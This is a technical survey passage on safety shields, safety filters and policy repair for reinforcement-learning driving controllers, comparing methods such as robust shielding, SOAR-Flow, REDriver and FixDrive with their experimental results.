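If the designers don't know the probabilities in a model, they can estimate them from data, but a plain estimate can be too low. Suppose a car makes 1,000 simulated left turns without a collision. A shield that relied on the observed rate of zero would treat the turn as harmless. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence interval instead. In this example, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the collision probability is 0.37%. If the model has 1,000 such probabilities and all the intervals must hold at once with 95% confidence, the upper limit rises to about 1.05%.

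The result is a robust Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. The shield assumes the worst values in every range. It also tracks a violation budget for the whole run, which addresses the accumulation of small risks. At each step, the policy divides its remaining budget $y$ among the possible next states, and the shield accepts a choice only if

$$\mathbb E_{(a,v)\sim\rho}\Big[\sup_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\mathbb E_{s'\sim\mu}\big[v(s')\big]\Big]\le y.$$

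Here $\rho$ is the policy's random choice of an action $a$ and a division $v$ of the budget, $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of plausible transition probabilities, and $v(s')$ is the budget assigned to the next state $s'$ (the formula omits the automaton's state). If the budget is 1% and the next state is equally likely to be an empty road or a busy junction, for example, the policy could assign 0.2% to the road and 1.8% to the junction, which averages 1%. The budget for a state must also be at least the risk that remains there even with the best driving.

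Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield accepts meets the required safety probability, provided that the true transition probabilities lie within the learned ranges. If the ranges have an overall confidence of 95%, there is up to a 5% chance that at least one true probability lies outside its range. Under further conditions, the best shielded policy approaches the best safe policy as the number of samples grows. The method needs a finite model of everything relevant to safety. Designers must also know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for any possible transition, because no amount of data can rule out an arbitrarily rare event.

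The team tested the shield on a media-streaming task, a grid world and a version of Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. The robust shields met the safety threshold in every test. Shields built on plain estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the threshold when samples were few. With too little data, the robust method sometimes could not produce a shield. Each safety measurement used only 15 test episodes, too few to check a demanding threshold closely.

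For driving, the main obstacle is the number of samples needed. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of a collision from one action in one state is below one in a million, a car would need to take that action in that state about 3.7 million times without a collision. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled every combination of state and action in a simulator, including the dangerous ones, which nobody could do on a road.

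### What a shielded policy learns

Suppose the policy requests an acceleration of 2 m/s² at the 42 m gap, the shield makes the car hold its speed instead, and the car receives a reward $r$. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways for the learning algorithm to record such a step.

| Method | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accelerate | $r$ |
| Adaption penalty | Accelerate | $r$ minus a penalty |
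| Safe action | Hold speed | $r$ |
| Both | Accelerate, and separately hold speed | $r$ minus a penalty, and $r$ |

The naive record teaches the policy that requesting acceleration here is fine, which is true only while the shield is active. Recording the safe action describes what the car did, but it can disrupt on-policy algorithms, which assume that all their data come from the current policy. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from actions that another controller chose. In the quadrotor experiments, recording the safe action helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement, perhaps because replacement changes the action more.

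In those experiments, the penalty produced the highest rewards and the fewest interventions, and even a constant penalty was enough. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, however, only an unpenalised version, in which the policy ranked three actions, found the best route. The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues is stronger evidence because it covers five algorithms, but they warn that other tasks may need a carefully tuned penalty. That means choosing a weight by hand again, although if the shield works, a bad choice can make the car drive worse without making it break the rule.

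A learning algorithm can still find the best safe policy when a shield restricts its actions. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield and its environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on such processes also converges with a shield. This requires that the policy receive the shield's internal state as an input and that the rule for choosing substitute actions stay fixed. An adaptive shield changes over time, so Feng and colleagues include its current bounds and remaining budget in the state.

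A more serious objection is that a shielded policy may never learn to be safe by itself, because it never experiences the consequences of the actions the shield blocks. Könighofer and colleagues tested this with a two-player version of the game Snake. Shielding improved performance during training in every case, but in most experiments the final policies behaved less safely than policies trained without a shield. Informed shields, which give the learner a negative reward for every blocked action, did not solve the problem.

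They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, and Alshiekh and colleagues conclude the same whether or not the learner is penalised. A permanent shield is reasonable as long as it works. If a sensor fault or a gap in the model disables it, the car falls back on a policy that may have come to rely on it, for example by requesting full acceleration in dense traffic because the shield has always braked. Engineers would not notice this reliance from the collision record alone, so they also have to monitor how often the shield intervenes. Policy repair goes further and retrains the network to need fewer interventions.

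## The case for teaching the policy from safety corrections

A shield can keep a car safe without correcting the policy behind it, which may propose the same bad action at the same junction for years. People who favour learning from corrections think this wastes information, because each intervention identifies a situation in which the policy fails and supplies an acceptable alternative. Engineers can turn that into a training example, and on this view the policy should keep learning until it rarely needs correcting. Fewer interventions would also reduce on-board computation and switching between controllers, which can make the drive jerky.

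*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to DAgger, an imitation learning method in which an expert gives the right action for states that the learner's own driving has reached. This addresses the way errors accumulate in behaviour cloning. In a later variant, HG-DAgger, a human supervisor decides when to take over. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, which treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the supervisor's action need not be close to the best one.

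A correction shows both that the policy's action was bad and that the supervisor took a different one. Methods differ in how much they rely on each fact.

### How the safety controller checks an action

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) introduced policy repair for a learned policy paired with a safety controller. The controller has a model $f$ of the vehicle and a function $\varphi$ that is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. For a rule in signal temporal logic, $\varphi$ can be the negated robustness.

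Before the car executes the policy's action, the controller looks for a sequence of actions $u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}$ that satisfies

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t),\qquad \varphi(x_{t+1})\le 0\quad (t=0,\dots,T-1),\qquad u_0=\pi_\theta(x_0).$$

The search needs to find only one such sequence, which is easier than finding the best one. If a sequence exists, the car executes the policy's action. If none exists, the controller drops the last condition, searches again, and executes the first action of the sequence it finds. If that search also fails, the model predicts that a violation within $T$ steps is unavoidable. To save time, the program first simulates the policy alone for $T$ steps and skips the search if the simulated drive is safe.

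Like the short check at the cliff edge in the previous section, this check covers only $T$ steps, so it can pass a car that is already going too fast to stop. The solver that Zhou and colleagues use also replaces the safety condition with a steep penalty, so it can return a reasonable action when no safe one exists, but its answer does not prove that the action is safe.

### Naive repair and its cost

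The aim of policy repair is to find network parameters for which the controller rarely changes the action:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{x}\Big[\mathbf 1\big\{\pi^{\text{safe}}(x,\pi_\theta(x))\neq\pi_\theta(x)\big\}\Big],$$

where $\pi^{\text{safe}}(x,\pi_\theta(x))$ is the action that the car executes after the check. (The definition printed in the paper has an equals sign here, which would minimize agreement with the controller, but the accompanying text requires the opposite.)

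Naive repair uses imitation to achieve this aim. The policy drives while the controller monitors it and intervenes when necessary, and a program records the state and the executed action at every step. The program adds these pairs to the recordings from earlier rounds and fine-tunes the network to reproduce all the recorded actions. The rounds continue until a whole batch of drives passes without an intervention or the program reaches a limit. Most of the recorded actions are the policy's own, so fine-tuning also trains the network to keep its existing behavior wherever the controller did not intervene.

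Zhou and colleagues treat a batch of drives without interventions as grounds for high confidence in the policy, and note that confidence grows with the number of drives. Each batch in their driving experiment had ten drives. A policy that needed help on one drive in five would still complete a batch of that size without interventions 11% of the time.

Imitating the corrected drives can also make the driving worse, because the safety controller does not try to drive well. To bound the loss, the paper assigns each step a cost between 0 and 1 and assumes that the original policy is optimal for that cost. Over a drive of $H$ steps, the expected extra cost of driving with the controller is at most

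$$\varepsilon_1H+\varepsilon_2(H-1)+\varepsilon_3\frac{(H-1)H}{2},$$

where $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions during a drive.

The first term covers the first intervention of a drive, which can affect up to $H$ steps. The second covers the last intervention, if there was an earlier one. The third covers everything in between. For each step there, the proof adds the highest possible cost of all later steps, and the sum $(H-1)+(H-2)+\dots+1$ gives the factor $(H-1)H/2$.

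For $H=400$, roughly the length of the drives in the experiment below, that factor is 79,800. The extra cost of a drive can't exceed 400, so the last term alone exceeds this maximum once $\varepsilon_3$ passes about 0.5%. This happens easily because the car makes a decision every 0.03 seconds, so a correction that lasts a tenth of a second already counts as three interventions.

The extra cost can grow at most in proportion to the length of the drive, because the total cost grows no faster than that. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it can grow with the square of the length, but a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. A drive without interventions is identical to the original policy's drive, and a drive with interventions costs at most $H$ more, so the expected extra cost is at most $\varepsilon_1H$. If 1% of 400-step drives need an intervention, that is at most 4. Zhou and colleagues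 are still right on the practical point that a network that copied the corrected drives perfectly would also copy their cost.

### Repair that changes the policy least

Since the original cost function may be unknown, Zhou and colleagues use the original policy $\pi_{\theta_0}$ as the standard of good driving. They look for the policy closest to $\pi_{\theta_0}$ that never triggers the controller.

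The difficulty is that the difference between two policies depends on the network's parameters, while safety depends on where the car goes. The algorithm connects the two through small changes to recorded drives. It starts from safe drives produced by naive repair and looks for changes $\delta x_t$ to the states and $\delta u_t$ to the actions. Leaving out some further approximations, it solves

$$\min_{\delta x,\,\delta u}\ \sum_t\Big\|\underbrace{u_t+\delta u_t-K_t\,\delta x_t}_{\text{new action at }x_t}-\pi_{\theta_0}(x_t)\Big\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\varphi(x_t+\delta x_t)\le 0,$$

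where $K_t$ describes how the current policy's action varies with the state. A linear approximation of the vehicle model ties each $\delta x_{t+1}$ to the changes one step earlier. The program then trains the network on the altered drives, runs naive repair again in case the new policy has become unsafe, and repeats the process until the difference from the original policy stops shrinking.

A small test used Mountaincar, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The original policy reached the top in 83.8 steps on average but broke a speed limit that Zhou and colleagues had added. Both repairs kept the car within the limit, with naive repair taking 89.3 steps and minimal repair 84.9.

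The driving test took place in a roundabout in the CARLA simulator, with no other traffic. The original policy had learned from manual driving at 8 m/s in the middle of the lane. Zhou and colleagues then placed a patch of road with no friction in its way. The rule was that whenever the car leaves its lane, it must return within 5 seconds, or

$$\mathsf G\big(\text{outside lane}\Rightarrow\mathsf F_{[0,5]}\,\text{inside lane}\big).$$

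| | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original policy | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| With safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| After naive repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| After minimal repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

On the ice, the original policy kept its speed but slid out of the lane and stayed out. The safety controller brought the car back, at one point slowing it almost to walking pace. After five rounds of naive repair, the policy no longer needed the controller, but it still slowed sharply and stayed farther from the lane centre than the controller had. Minimal repair took another 25 rounds and was better on all four measures.

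When the ice was later removed, the naively repaired policy cut across the inner lane boundary, because it had learned to steer inwards where the ice had been, whether or not the car was sliding. The minimally repaired policy stayed in its lane. The experiment covers one roundabout and one slippery patch. The car's position was part of the state, so either policy could have memorized the location of the ice, and a patch elsewhere would have been a more demanding test.

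Someone might want a policy that needs no controller because the controller is slow. Its search took 0.39 seconds on average, 13 times the control interval of 0.03 seconds, while the network took 0.0003 seconds. A simulator can pause during the search, but a real car at 8 m/s would travel about 3 m. With this solver, a program could compute corrections from a recording after the drive and use them for training, but not to protect the car during that drive.

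### Policies that rely on their filter

As the previous section described, a policy can come to rely on its shield. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this reliance with a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so the reward for following the path pulled the drone towards a violation. They subtracted a penalty for each correction,

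$$r-\alpha\,\lVert u-u^{\text{safe}}\rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is the action that the policy proposed and $u^{\text{safe}}$ the one that the drone executed. The highest possible return was 250.

| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a penalty weight of 1 or less, the drone flew well with the filter on but could barely follow the path without it. A weight of 10 removed the gap between filtered and unfiltered performance and kept the return within 2% of the best. But the results without the filter varied much more (a standard deviation of 50 against 14), and every version still broke some constraints once the filter was off. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter even after training with penalties.

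Recording only the corrected action does not prevent this reliance, because the learner gets no evidence that its own proposal was wrong. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) used two learning algorithms to train policies to balance a pendulum. When a safe controller replaced bad actions and the learner received only the replacements, the trained policies proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. Policies that also received their own bad actions, with a large penalty attached, never did.

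The policy can learn from a safety correction during operation without executing the bad action. In the architecture of Phan and colleagues, a baseline controller takes over when the network proposes an unrecoverable action, while the network keeps proposing actions in the background. At each step, a program simulates what the network's action would have led to, assigns the reward or penalty, and retrains the network. Control returns to the network once, for example, a simulation of the next few steps predicts no further takeover. The method needs a vehicle model that is accurate for at least one step.

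Zhou and colleagues eliminated interventions through imitation alone, which seems to conflict with the pendulum result. The results probably differ because their controller corrected each new version of the policy and because they used supervised learning, which directly changes the policy's output in the corrected state. *CBF-RL* (2025), by contrast, combines filtering during training with a reward for staying clear of the limits. A humanoid robot trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a filter at run time.

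### SOAR-Flow

SOAR-Flow, the method of Li and colleagues, trains the policy both to imitate corrections and to avoid needing them. The policy uses a network to gradually transform random noise into a driving target up to 10 m ahead and 3.7 m to either side. A separate controller then steers towards the target. The policy first learns from recorded drives, then keeps learning behind a filter.

**The filter.** Before the vehicle moves, the filter plans a short path to the target and checks each predicted step. Every control barrier function $h$ must satisfy

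$$h(\xi_{k+1})\ge\rho\,h(\xi_k),\qquad 0\le\rho<1,$$

where $\xi_k$ is the predicted state of the vehicle. If $h$ is the spare clearance from an obstacle and $\rho$ is 0.8, for example, a margin of 1 m may shrink to 0.8 m in one step and to 0.64 m in the next. The path must also end in a state from which a backup controller can keep the vehicle safe. This closes the gap that let the car in the earlier example drive towards a wall. If the target fails the check, the filter looks for another one that passes.

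These constraints are barrier functions, not temporal-logic formulas. They limit how the vehicle's state can change from one step to the next, so they cannot directly express a rule such as stopping for 3 seconds before a stop line. SOAR-Flow is evidence for learning from a filter's corrections, but applying it to traffic rules would require a filter derived from those rules.

**Learning values.** The critic credits each reward to the action the vehicle executed, which is the "safe action" method from the previous section.

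Cal-QL stops pushing value estimates down once they fall below the return in the recordings. SOAR-Flow's critic also uses this method, but makes the cutoff gradual by multiplying the push by $\Phi\big((Q-b)/\sigma\big)$, where $Q$ is the value estimate, $b$ the recorded return, $\sigma$ the predicted spread of returns, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With $b=8$ and $\sigma=1$, the push has 98% of its full strength at an estimate of 10, 50% at 8, and 2% at 6.

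**Learning from corrections.** Where the filter left the action alone, training moves the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. Where the filter intervened, training moves the policy's target towards the corrected one. An additional network predicts how much help the vehicle will need later:

$$P(s,a)=(1-\gamma_P)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty}\gamma_P^{\ell}\,\iota_{t+\ell}\Big],$$

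where $\iota$ is 1 at a step with an intervention and 0 otherwise. $P$ is 1 if every future step needs a correction and 0 if none does. The prediction matters because the mistake often comes earlier than the correction. A vehicle that enters a gap between two obstacles too fast may pass the check on entry and need several corrections further on.

The complete training objective for the policy is

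$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{value}}+\lambda\big(\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}+\mathbb E[P]\big).$$

**Fading guidance.** The weight $\lambda$ follows the average predicted need for help, $\bar P$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,(\bar P-\kappa\lambda),$$

with limits at zero and a fixed maximum. For a constant $\bar P$, the weight settles at $\bar P/\kappa$ if that value lies within the limits. As the policy needs less help, the pull towards the filter's choices weakens and the task reward increasingly determines what it learns. The filter stays on during training whatever the weight.

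### Results in simulation and on a vehicle

Li and colleagues first tested SOAR-Flow in the MetaDrive simulator. They trained the initial policy on drives by a conventional controller in ten scenes. The policy then learned online for a million steps in 20 other scenes. They evaluated it in those same 20 scenes, so the scores do not measure performance on new roads. The table gives averages over five training runs. Return and success were measured without the filter, and the correction rate with it. A drive counts as a success only if the car arrives without a collision, a road departure or any other safety cost.

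| | Return | Success | Steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter and controller, no learning | 350.0 | 100% | – |
| Policy before online learning | 309.1 | 70% | 3.33% |
| Value learning alone | 278.2 | 42% | 37.11% |
| SOAR-Flow without imitation of corrections | 335.8 | 86.4% | 4.98% |
| SOAR-Flow without prediction of interventions | 341.6 | 91.6% | 1.98% |
| SOAR-Flow without calibrated values | 338.0 | 92.0% | 2.50% |
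| SOAR-Flow | 352.3 | 100% | 0.72% |

Value learning alone made the policy worse than at the start, and the filter corrected more than a third of its steps. Safe exploration was therefore not enough to improve the policy. Among SOAR-Flow's components, imitating corrections mattered most. Without it, the policy needed more correction after online learning than before. Gaussian-DSAC, an existing algorithm that also models the spread of returns, reached a return of 343.5 with 2.68% of steps corrected, so a large part of the gain does not depend on SOAR-Flow's own additions.

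The trials on an uncrewed ground vehicle are more relevant to learning in service, although the vehicle drove around set obstacles, not in traffic. A human driver recorded 24 drives past an obstacle, 12 on each side. The policy then kept learning on two new layouts, one that blocked a familiar route and one that required a figure of eight. On the blocked route, its return rose from 311.2 to 350.8 and its correction rate fell from 4.31% to 0.68%. On the figure of eight, its success rate rose from 65% to 100%.

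Li and colleagues then froze the policy and tested it on a layout it had never encountered, a right-angled bend with two obstacles. It succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 55% for the policy before online learning, 90% for Gaussian-DSAC and 85% for the fixed filter and controller. With 20 trials per method, the lead over the fixed filter is two trials. In one failure shown in the paper, the fixed filter hit the second obstacle, illustrating how a locally safe path can leave too little room for the next manoeuvre.

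An earlier study by much of the same team, *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), used human takeovers on a real vehicle. The takeover rate fell over the first 40,000 steps, then rose at about 50,000 when the team added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle completed the route without help. A policy that rarely needs intervention in the conditions it has practised can therefore need it more often when those conditions change.

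### Does the policy copy a cautious controller?

Phan and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that a network trained on the baseline controller's actions learns to imitate that controller and may lose performance. A safety controller only has to prevent violations, so it may brake hard where a good driver would make a small, early steering correction.

The CARLA results support this objection to naive repair. The controller slowed the car to 1.2 m/s, and the policy that imitated the corrected drives slowed to 2.4 m/s, although the minimally repaired policy managed 5.2 m/s under the same rule. Minimal repair avoids most of the caution by imitating the original policy instead of the corrected drives. As a result, it keeps the original policy's flaws wherever they do not break the rule, and it does not train the car to drive better than it did before.

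SOAR-Flow can in principle surpass both teachers because it also learns from the task reward. Li and colleagues note that a controller minimizing cost over a short horizon may not earn the most reward over a whole drive. In MetaDrive, the learned policy's return was 352.3 and the fixed controller's was 350.0. The policy did no worse than the controller, but its lead of 2.3 is little more than the standard deviation between training runs (2.1).

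The vehicle trials are stronger evidence against the objection. On the figure of eight, the learned policy finished in 15.36 seconds, compared with 16.72 for the fixed controller. It also left slightly more clearance (0.80 m against 0.78 m). A policy that only copied the controller would be unlikely to drive both faster and farther from the obstacles. The human demonstrations don't explain the speed either, since the policy that had learned only from them took 18.21 seconds.

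Theory also suggests that filtering need not make a policy overly cautious. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the best policy within its constraints while a filter keeps it inside the safe set. Excess caution must then have another cause, such as imitation of the filter's substitute actions or a safe set that is too small. For example, a rule that requires far too large a gap can shrink the safe set so much that even the best policy within it will hold up traffic.

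### When a human driver corrects too late

Human corrections have a different fault. Drivers often take over only after the car has started to go wrong, and they sometimes take over when its plan was fine. Suppose the car plans 6 seconds ahead and the driver takes over after 4. The recorded path then contains 4 seconds of the car's mistake followed by 2 seconds of correction, and a network that imitates it learns to make the mistake before correcting it.

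Ren and colleagues addressed this problem using 11,162 takeovers from vehicles in three Chinese cities. Their method shifts the human correction earlier in half-second steps, so in the example it might begin after 3 seconds instead of 4. It discards a shifted path if the path's initial speed or heading no longer fits the car's. The method also includes variations of the car's own plans as candidates, in case the takeover was unnecessary.

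A separate network then scores the candidates. It learns from ordinary driving which paths are desirable, and from takeovers which recorded paths to rank lower. The best candidate replaces the recorded path as a training target only in the 6 seconds before a takeover, and only if it scores clearly higher.

In closed-loop tests on scenes reconstructed from real drives, the deployed model succeeded in 70.87% of cases. Training it to imitate the takeovers directly raised this to 75.30%, and training it on the revised targets raised it to 81.60%. Most of the improvement therefore came from revising the targets rather than copying the takeovers exactly. All the training took place offline on stored logs, so the model was updated between software releases, not while the vehicles were driving.

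### Repair without forgetting

Retraining on corrections can also damage behaviour that was already good, because changing a shared network to correct one situation also affects its output in others. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) lists the method of Zhou and colleagues among those that fine-tune the network and so cannot guarantee that repair will finish or even make progress. Only a separate check afterwards can establish that the retrained policy is safe.

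Kresse and colleagues' own method uses controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each. When verification finds a possible violation, the program searches backwards for a point from which a safe continuation still exists, then changes only the cells it needs to. They proved that this procedure terminates and used it to repair controllers for three simulated tasks. A large network that drives from camera images does not have such a finite table.

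Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, pursue the same aim with a neural planner. They keep the original policy $\pi$ fixed and add a correction $\delta$ behind a gate $g$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$\pi_r(s)=\pi(s)+g(s)\,\delta(s).$$

The gate should open only in states where the original policy would eventually cause an accident but a correction can still bring the car back to a state that policy can handle. To find these states, training assigns a value of 1 to states from which the original policy stays safe and 0 to unsafe states. Any other state gets $\beta$ times the highest value reachable in one step, with $\beta$ below 1. If $\beta$ is 0.9, a state three steps from recovery has a value of about 0.73. Because the value falls with each extra step, the correction learns to return control as quickly as possible.

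An experiment compared the gated correction with reinforcement learning that retrained the whole network on the same unsafe scenarios. It used 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, and the original policy handled 1,464 of them safely.

| | Unsafe scenarios repaired (of 244) | Safe scenarios made unsafe (of 1,464) | Safe in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | – | – | 1,464 |
| Whole network retrained | 111 | 593 | 982 |
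| Gated correction | 117 | 13 | 1,568 |

Retraining the whole network repaired nearly as many failures but created more than five times as many new ones. The risk of new failures is probably lower than this comparison suggests, because the training data contained only scenarios in which the original policy had failed. Naive repair, by contrast, also trains on the actions that the controller did not change.

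The gated correction still failed to repair more than half of the unsafe scenarios. Neural networks estimate when the gate should open, so the guarantee that Guan and Li prove for exact values does not fully apply. The correction also remains in the car, where it was active 39% of the time in the scenarios that the original policy had handled unsafely. In that respect, it resembles a learned safety filter more than a policy that no longer needs one.

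## The case for correcting plans and leaving the network unchanged

Guan and Li trained a correction but left the original network unchanged. Some researchers train nothing at all. When the car is about to break a rule, a program changes the planned path, or the settings of the planner that produces it, without changing the network's weights.

The main attraction of correcting plans is that engineers can inspect the change and undo it. They can read a setting such as "stay 10 m behind the vehicle ahead", test it, and delete it if it causes trouble. They can't read a change to a million weights in this way. They can restore an earlier version of the network, but that also removes everything else it has learned since.

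Some of these changes last for a single plan, and others stay in force on later drives.

### Correcting one planned path

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, correct single plans in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo is modular: separate programs perceive the scene, predict how other road users will move, plan a path, and turn the path into steering and braking. REDriver sits between the planner and the controller. It computes the STL robustness of each planned path, given the predicted traffic, before the car drives it. The aim is to gain as much robustness as possible for each unit of change:

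$$\max\;\frac{\rho(\varphi,\tau')-\rho(\varphi,\tau)}{|\gamma'-\gamma|+|\zeta'-\zeta|},$$

where $\gamma$ is the planned path, $\zeta$ the control commands and $\tau$ the resulting drive, and the primes mark the corrected versions.

In the paper's example, a car is 44 m from a stop line. The rule, slightly simplified, is that if the light is red and the car is within 2 m of the line, its speed must fall below 0.5 m/s within 3 seconds. The plan takes the car over the line at 3.9 m/s just as the light turns red.

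| Time (s) | Distance to line (m) | Predicted light | Robustness so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.00 | Green | 42.00 |
| 2 | 30.66 | Yellow | 28.66 |
| 4 | 19.17 | Yellow | 17.17 |
| 6 | 8.15 | Yellow | 6.15 |
| 8 | −0.75 | Red | 0 |

REDriver counts a robustness of zero as a violation. It looks for the first moment at which the robustness falls below a threshold $\theta$, which sets how cautious the correction is. With $\theta=10$, that moment is 6 seconds. The program then differentiates the robustness with respect to each quantity that the car controls at that moment, using a smoothed minimum and maximum like those of Li, Ma and Belta. The derivative is 0.5 for the distance to the stop line, 0.5 for the distance to the junction, and almost zero for speed. The program changes the quantity with the largest derivative $D$ by

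$$\delta=\frac{\theta-\rho}{D}=\frac{10-6.15}{0.5}=7.7\text{ m},$$

so it moves the planned position at 6 seconds back by 7.7 m. The robustness at that point rises to 13.85, which overshoots the target because moving the car changes both distances at once. If a change lowers the robustness, the program halves it until the robustness rises. Sun and colleagues prove that a small enough change always raises the smoothed robustness, but this does not mean that the corrected plan satisfies the rule.

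In the example, the program changes only one point, so the new plan still takes the car over the line at 8 seconds. No car could follow this plan, because it covers 3.3 m in the two seconds before the changed point and 16.6 m in the two seconds after it, while the planned speeds stay between 3.9 and 5.4 m/s. Sun and colleagues leave out the link between position and speed because modelling it would amount to rebuilding the planner. The method works only because Apollo keeps making new plans, which gives REDriver more chances to correct them as the car approaches the line.

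A planner can avoid such inconsistencies by applying the rule while it builds the path. *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates many random variations of the control inputs, averages them with more weight on the better ones, and pushes the result towards satisfying a control barrier function that changes over time. For example, if a vehicle starts at position −2 and must reach 0 or beyond within 5 seconds, the function can be $h(x,t)=x+5-t$. The lowest position it allows rises from −5 at the start to 0 at 5 seconds, so the vehicle must move forward to stay within the limit. The method excludes formulas with "or" and formulas that place one temporal operator inside another, such as "whenever the gap is too short, restore it within 3 seconds". The paper tests the method on simulated rovers and a quadcopter,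 not cars.

### REDriver on Chinese traffic law

Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in simulated scenarios where Apollo was known to break Chinese traffic law. The table shows how many of 100 runs with Apollo 7.0 obeyed the traffic-light rules at three junctions.

| Junction | Apollo alone | $\theta=0$ | $\theta=0.6$ | $\theta=1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 98 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 91 | 35 |
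| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 43 |

REDriver often corrects a plan too late when the threshold is 0. At a threshold of 1, it also changes many lawful plans, because their robustness is often about 1. At the T-junction, it changed 52% of plans with a threshold of 1 and 8% with a threshold of 0.6. The threshold therefore needs tuning, much like a weight in a reward.

At the first two junctions, Apollo wrongly stopped at a green light when it had room to go. REDriver made the car go, and the average journey time through the double-lined junction fell from 71 to 45 seconds. At the T-junction, heavy traffic led Apollo to issue stop commands, which override the planned path, so some corrections had no effect. With 100 runs per setting, the rise from 45 to 55 there could be due to chance.

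The check took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12, which added roughly 4% to 6% to Apollo's planning time. REDriver is much faster than the safety controller of Zhou and colleagues because it looks for one improvement to the plan instead of a whole sequence of safe actions.

### Turning a violation into a stored repair

REDriver retains nothing from its corrections, so if Apollo plans badly at the same junction every morning, REDriver has to catch the fault every morning. In *FIXDRIVE*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) regard such corrections as a last resort and find them hard for people to interpret. Their program, FixDrive, turns a recorded violation into a readable rule that changes Apollo's settings on later drives.

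FixDrive first finds two moments in the recording. The near miss is when the robustness of the drive so far first falls to a chosen threshold, and the violation is when it first falls to zero or less. Suppose the speed limit is 60 km/h and the car gains 1 km/h per step from a standstill. With a threshold of 5, the near miss is at step 55 and the violation is at step 60.

A program then draws both moments as pictures that show the road users, their speeds and their predicted paths. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that accepts images, receives the pictures, the text of the rule, the weather and Apollo's current settings. It returns a small program in μDrive, a language that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) designed so that passengers could tell a car how to drive. An enforced output format ensures valid syntax.

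A μDrive rule has a triggering event, optional conditions, one or more actions, and an optional event that ends it. One example is "on entering a junction, if the light is green and an obstacle is within 20 m, cruise at 30 km/h until leaving the junction". Most actions set a parameter of the planner, such as the following distance, and take effect in about 0.1 seconds. Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for ten scenarios in which Apollo had complied in at most 40% of runs, and compliance rose to 100% in all ten. The language can therefore express useful repairs, although in some cases a person also told the car when to stop and go during the drive.

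GPT-4 Turbo was less reliable than the human authors. Sun and colleagues generated 20 programs for each of eight scenarios and tested each program in simulation.

| Fault | Generated programs that worked | Runs that passed with REDriver |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to give way when turning on green | 30% | 0% |
| Fails to give way at a stop sign | 50% | 0% |
| Enters a junction on yellow | 45% | 60% |
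| Enters a junction on red | 100% | 85% |
| Stops behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% |
| Drives too fast in fog or rain | 100% | 100% |
| Enters a congested junction | 50% | 0% |
| Gets stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 15% | 0% |

The two columns measure different things. FixDrive eventually produced a program for every scenario that passed all its runs, but passing all runs was also the team's condition for counting a program as working.

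The first row shows why a stored repair can succeed where a momentary correction fails. Apollo predicted that the oncoming car would not be in the way, so the plan looked lawful and REDriver had no violation to correct. FixDrive worked from a recording of the crash, and one of its repairs increased the following, yielding and overtaking distances whenever a vehicle was within 10 m ahead. This helped even though the prediction was still wrong.

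The $0.08 per violation in the paper's title is the price of one generated program. If 15% of programs work, a working one takes almost seven attempts on average and costs about $0.51, plus the cost of simulations to test them all. This is still small compared with the cost of a software release. Analysing a recording and generating the first program took 3.5 to 12 minutes on a desktop computer.

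The choice of near-miss threshold is a bigger concern. Of the seven values the team tried, only a threshold of 15 led to a repair for all eight scenarios, and the main results use that value on the same eight scenarios. In the turning scenario, the pictures showed the car already blocking the other vehicle at lower thresholds, and not yet turning at higher ones. A new kind of incident may need another threshold. When the model received only text, without the pictures, its success rate was 20% or less in seven of the eight scenarios.

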